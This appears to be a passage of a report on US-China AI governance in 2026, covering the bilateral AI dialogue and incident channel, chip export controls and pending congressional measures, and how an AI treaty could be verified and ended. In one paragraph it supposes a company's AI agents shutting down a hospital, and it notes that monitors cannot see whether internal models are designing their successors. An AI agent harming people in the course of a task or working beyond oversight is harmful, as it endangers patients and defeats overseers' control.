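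The opposing argument is that China is a serious competitor whatever its leaders intend. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On this view, a country that restrains its AI development alone gives its rival the lead without making anyone safer.

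This is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone. It is much weaker against audits and incident reports, which hardly slow a developer down. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days falls in between. One wait would use up two or three months of a seven-month lead, and waits before successive models would add up unless Chinese companies also slowed down.

Some scholars accept the rivalry and try to make it less dangerous. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power threatens to attack the other's AI infrastructure to deter it from rushing to build superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence inspired the idea, but a missile launch is much easier to recognise than such an effort. A government that misread its rival's progress might attack a data centre for no good reason.

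### From the September agreement to Shenzhen

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, their governments announced talks on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name sounds more ambitious than the talks are, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one simply says "AI".

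The channel could be valuable after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. If a Chinese company's agents shut down an American hospital, Washington would urgently need to know whether Beijing had ordered it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two must agree on which incidents to tell each other about. The United States has no such federal requirement, though the FRONTIER Act would create one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

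Bessent described a slightly larger agenda on 10 November, though nothing in it would limit what either country builds. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and misunderstandings, but warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

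In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle" it (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account named no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

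Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. This agreement would be the most important result of the meeting, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement. Neither government has said how it would check that the other complied.

Trump and Xi have each taken the position on regulation that serves his country's place in the competition, as we would expect from Sears's argument. Xi sounds much friendlier to regulation than Trump, and has proposed a world organisation for AI, which he promoted at a 2025 summit described in Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Common limits would suit a country that is behind, just as the 1970 Soviet proposal on multiple warheads would have let Moscow catch up. The incident channel is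 a small exception, because both governments accept that some accidents could hurt them equally.

### Do export controls restrain AI or only a rival?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

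The November rule is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This allows training of small models but obstructs training at the frontier. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 750 of them would take about 15 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, but more than four years to complete one of 10²⁶, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

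But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that this limit depends on who the customer is. An American company could rent a hundred times as many chips in the same building to train a more dangerous model without reaching the limit, so the rule by itself restrains a rival but not the technology.

Congress is close to going further. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders have agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill.

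| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, limit remote access to advanced chips, and give Congress more oversight of exports |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and extend American controls to foreign suppliers |

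Eastland reports that the first measure, a ban on sales, would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent. The last lawmaker who had to approve the measures did so on 3 December, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. In November the administration had still not endorsed the measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

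An espionage scandal helped speed up the chip measures and, like the Soviet atomic test of 1949, drew attention to the rival. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Five weeks later the chip measures had cleared their main obstacles, whereas the attack on Hugging Face in July had still not produced a federal safety law. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Senate had already put the chip measures in its version of the defence bill. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that a House committee had also approved a similar bill in January, by 42 votes to 2.

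Export controls could still help restrain AI indirectly. If they widen the American lead, American companies would have more time to be careful, and Anthropic has made any pause conditional on a significant lead. However, neither the rule nor the three measures would require a company to use the extra time for safety, and it could instead use that time to get further ahead.

Controls may also push China to stop relying on American suppliers. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that strict export rules on satellites, which he voted for in 1998, encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, though these figures do not show that the controls caused the increase. Bessent says Chinese companies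 have ordered few of the older Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because China wants its own supply.

The controls also strain relations with China. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and the two countries' trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If the dispute grows, the AI dialogue could turn into another argument about chips, as the 2024 talks did.

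### What another country could verify

Critics cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* say that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for nuclear governance methods to work. It is a general-purpose technology, private companies develop it, people disagree about its risks, and it is digital and hard to detect.

Methods for verifying nuclear agreements apply only partly to AI. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require governments to locate existing chips, track new ones and keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility.

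| Activity | How another country could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large training sites | Electricity use, intelligence and inspections | Work spread over many small sites |
| Advanced chips | Factory and sales records, tracking devices | Smuggled chips and older ones that nobody recorded |
| Declared safety tests | Sharing the methods and repeating the tests | Models that a company never declared |
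| Better algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | Discoveries that researchers keep to themselves |
| AI used inside a company | Monitoring whether chips are training or running models | What the running models are working on |

The first three are the most promising. The Chip Security Act, itself a product of the rivalry, would require tracking equipment that could also be used for a treaty. But the Act would only give Washington information about where American chips had gone, and Beijing would learn nothing about American data centres. A treaty would have to provide this kind of information to both sides and cover Huawei's chips.

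Research on algorithms is much harder to police. Scher and colleagues would enforce their limits on it partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which would probably work better in the United States, where a dissenting researcher can go to a newspaper, than in China. An American senator could reasonably object that only American violations were likely to be caught.

Internal use is nearly as hard to observe. A monitor might know that a company's chips were running a finished model but not whether the model was answering customers or designing its successor. In 1963 negotiators got around the dispute over inspections by exempting underground tests, but an AI treaty that exempted algorithms and internal use would leave much of the danger unregulated.

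A country that stopped frontier development while its rival secretly continued could also lose far more than the United States did when the Soviet Union cheated on biological weapons.

### How an agreement would end

Governments will also want to know how they could get out of an agreement. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that they mainly explain how one country can leave. None set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. An AI agreement would need such criteria, because most of its supporters want development to resume once it is safe.

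A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show that development is safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but governments might not accept its verdict. As a compromise, Finke recommends that the agreement set up a new organisation at the start. After a fixed period, that organisation would specify the conditions under which development could safely continue.

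Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke chose this period to give the remaining members time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. The notice offers less protection against a member that has quietly improved its algorithms, because that member could leave with its methods ready and start training in data centres it already owned.
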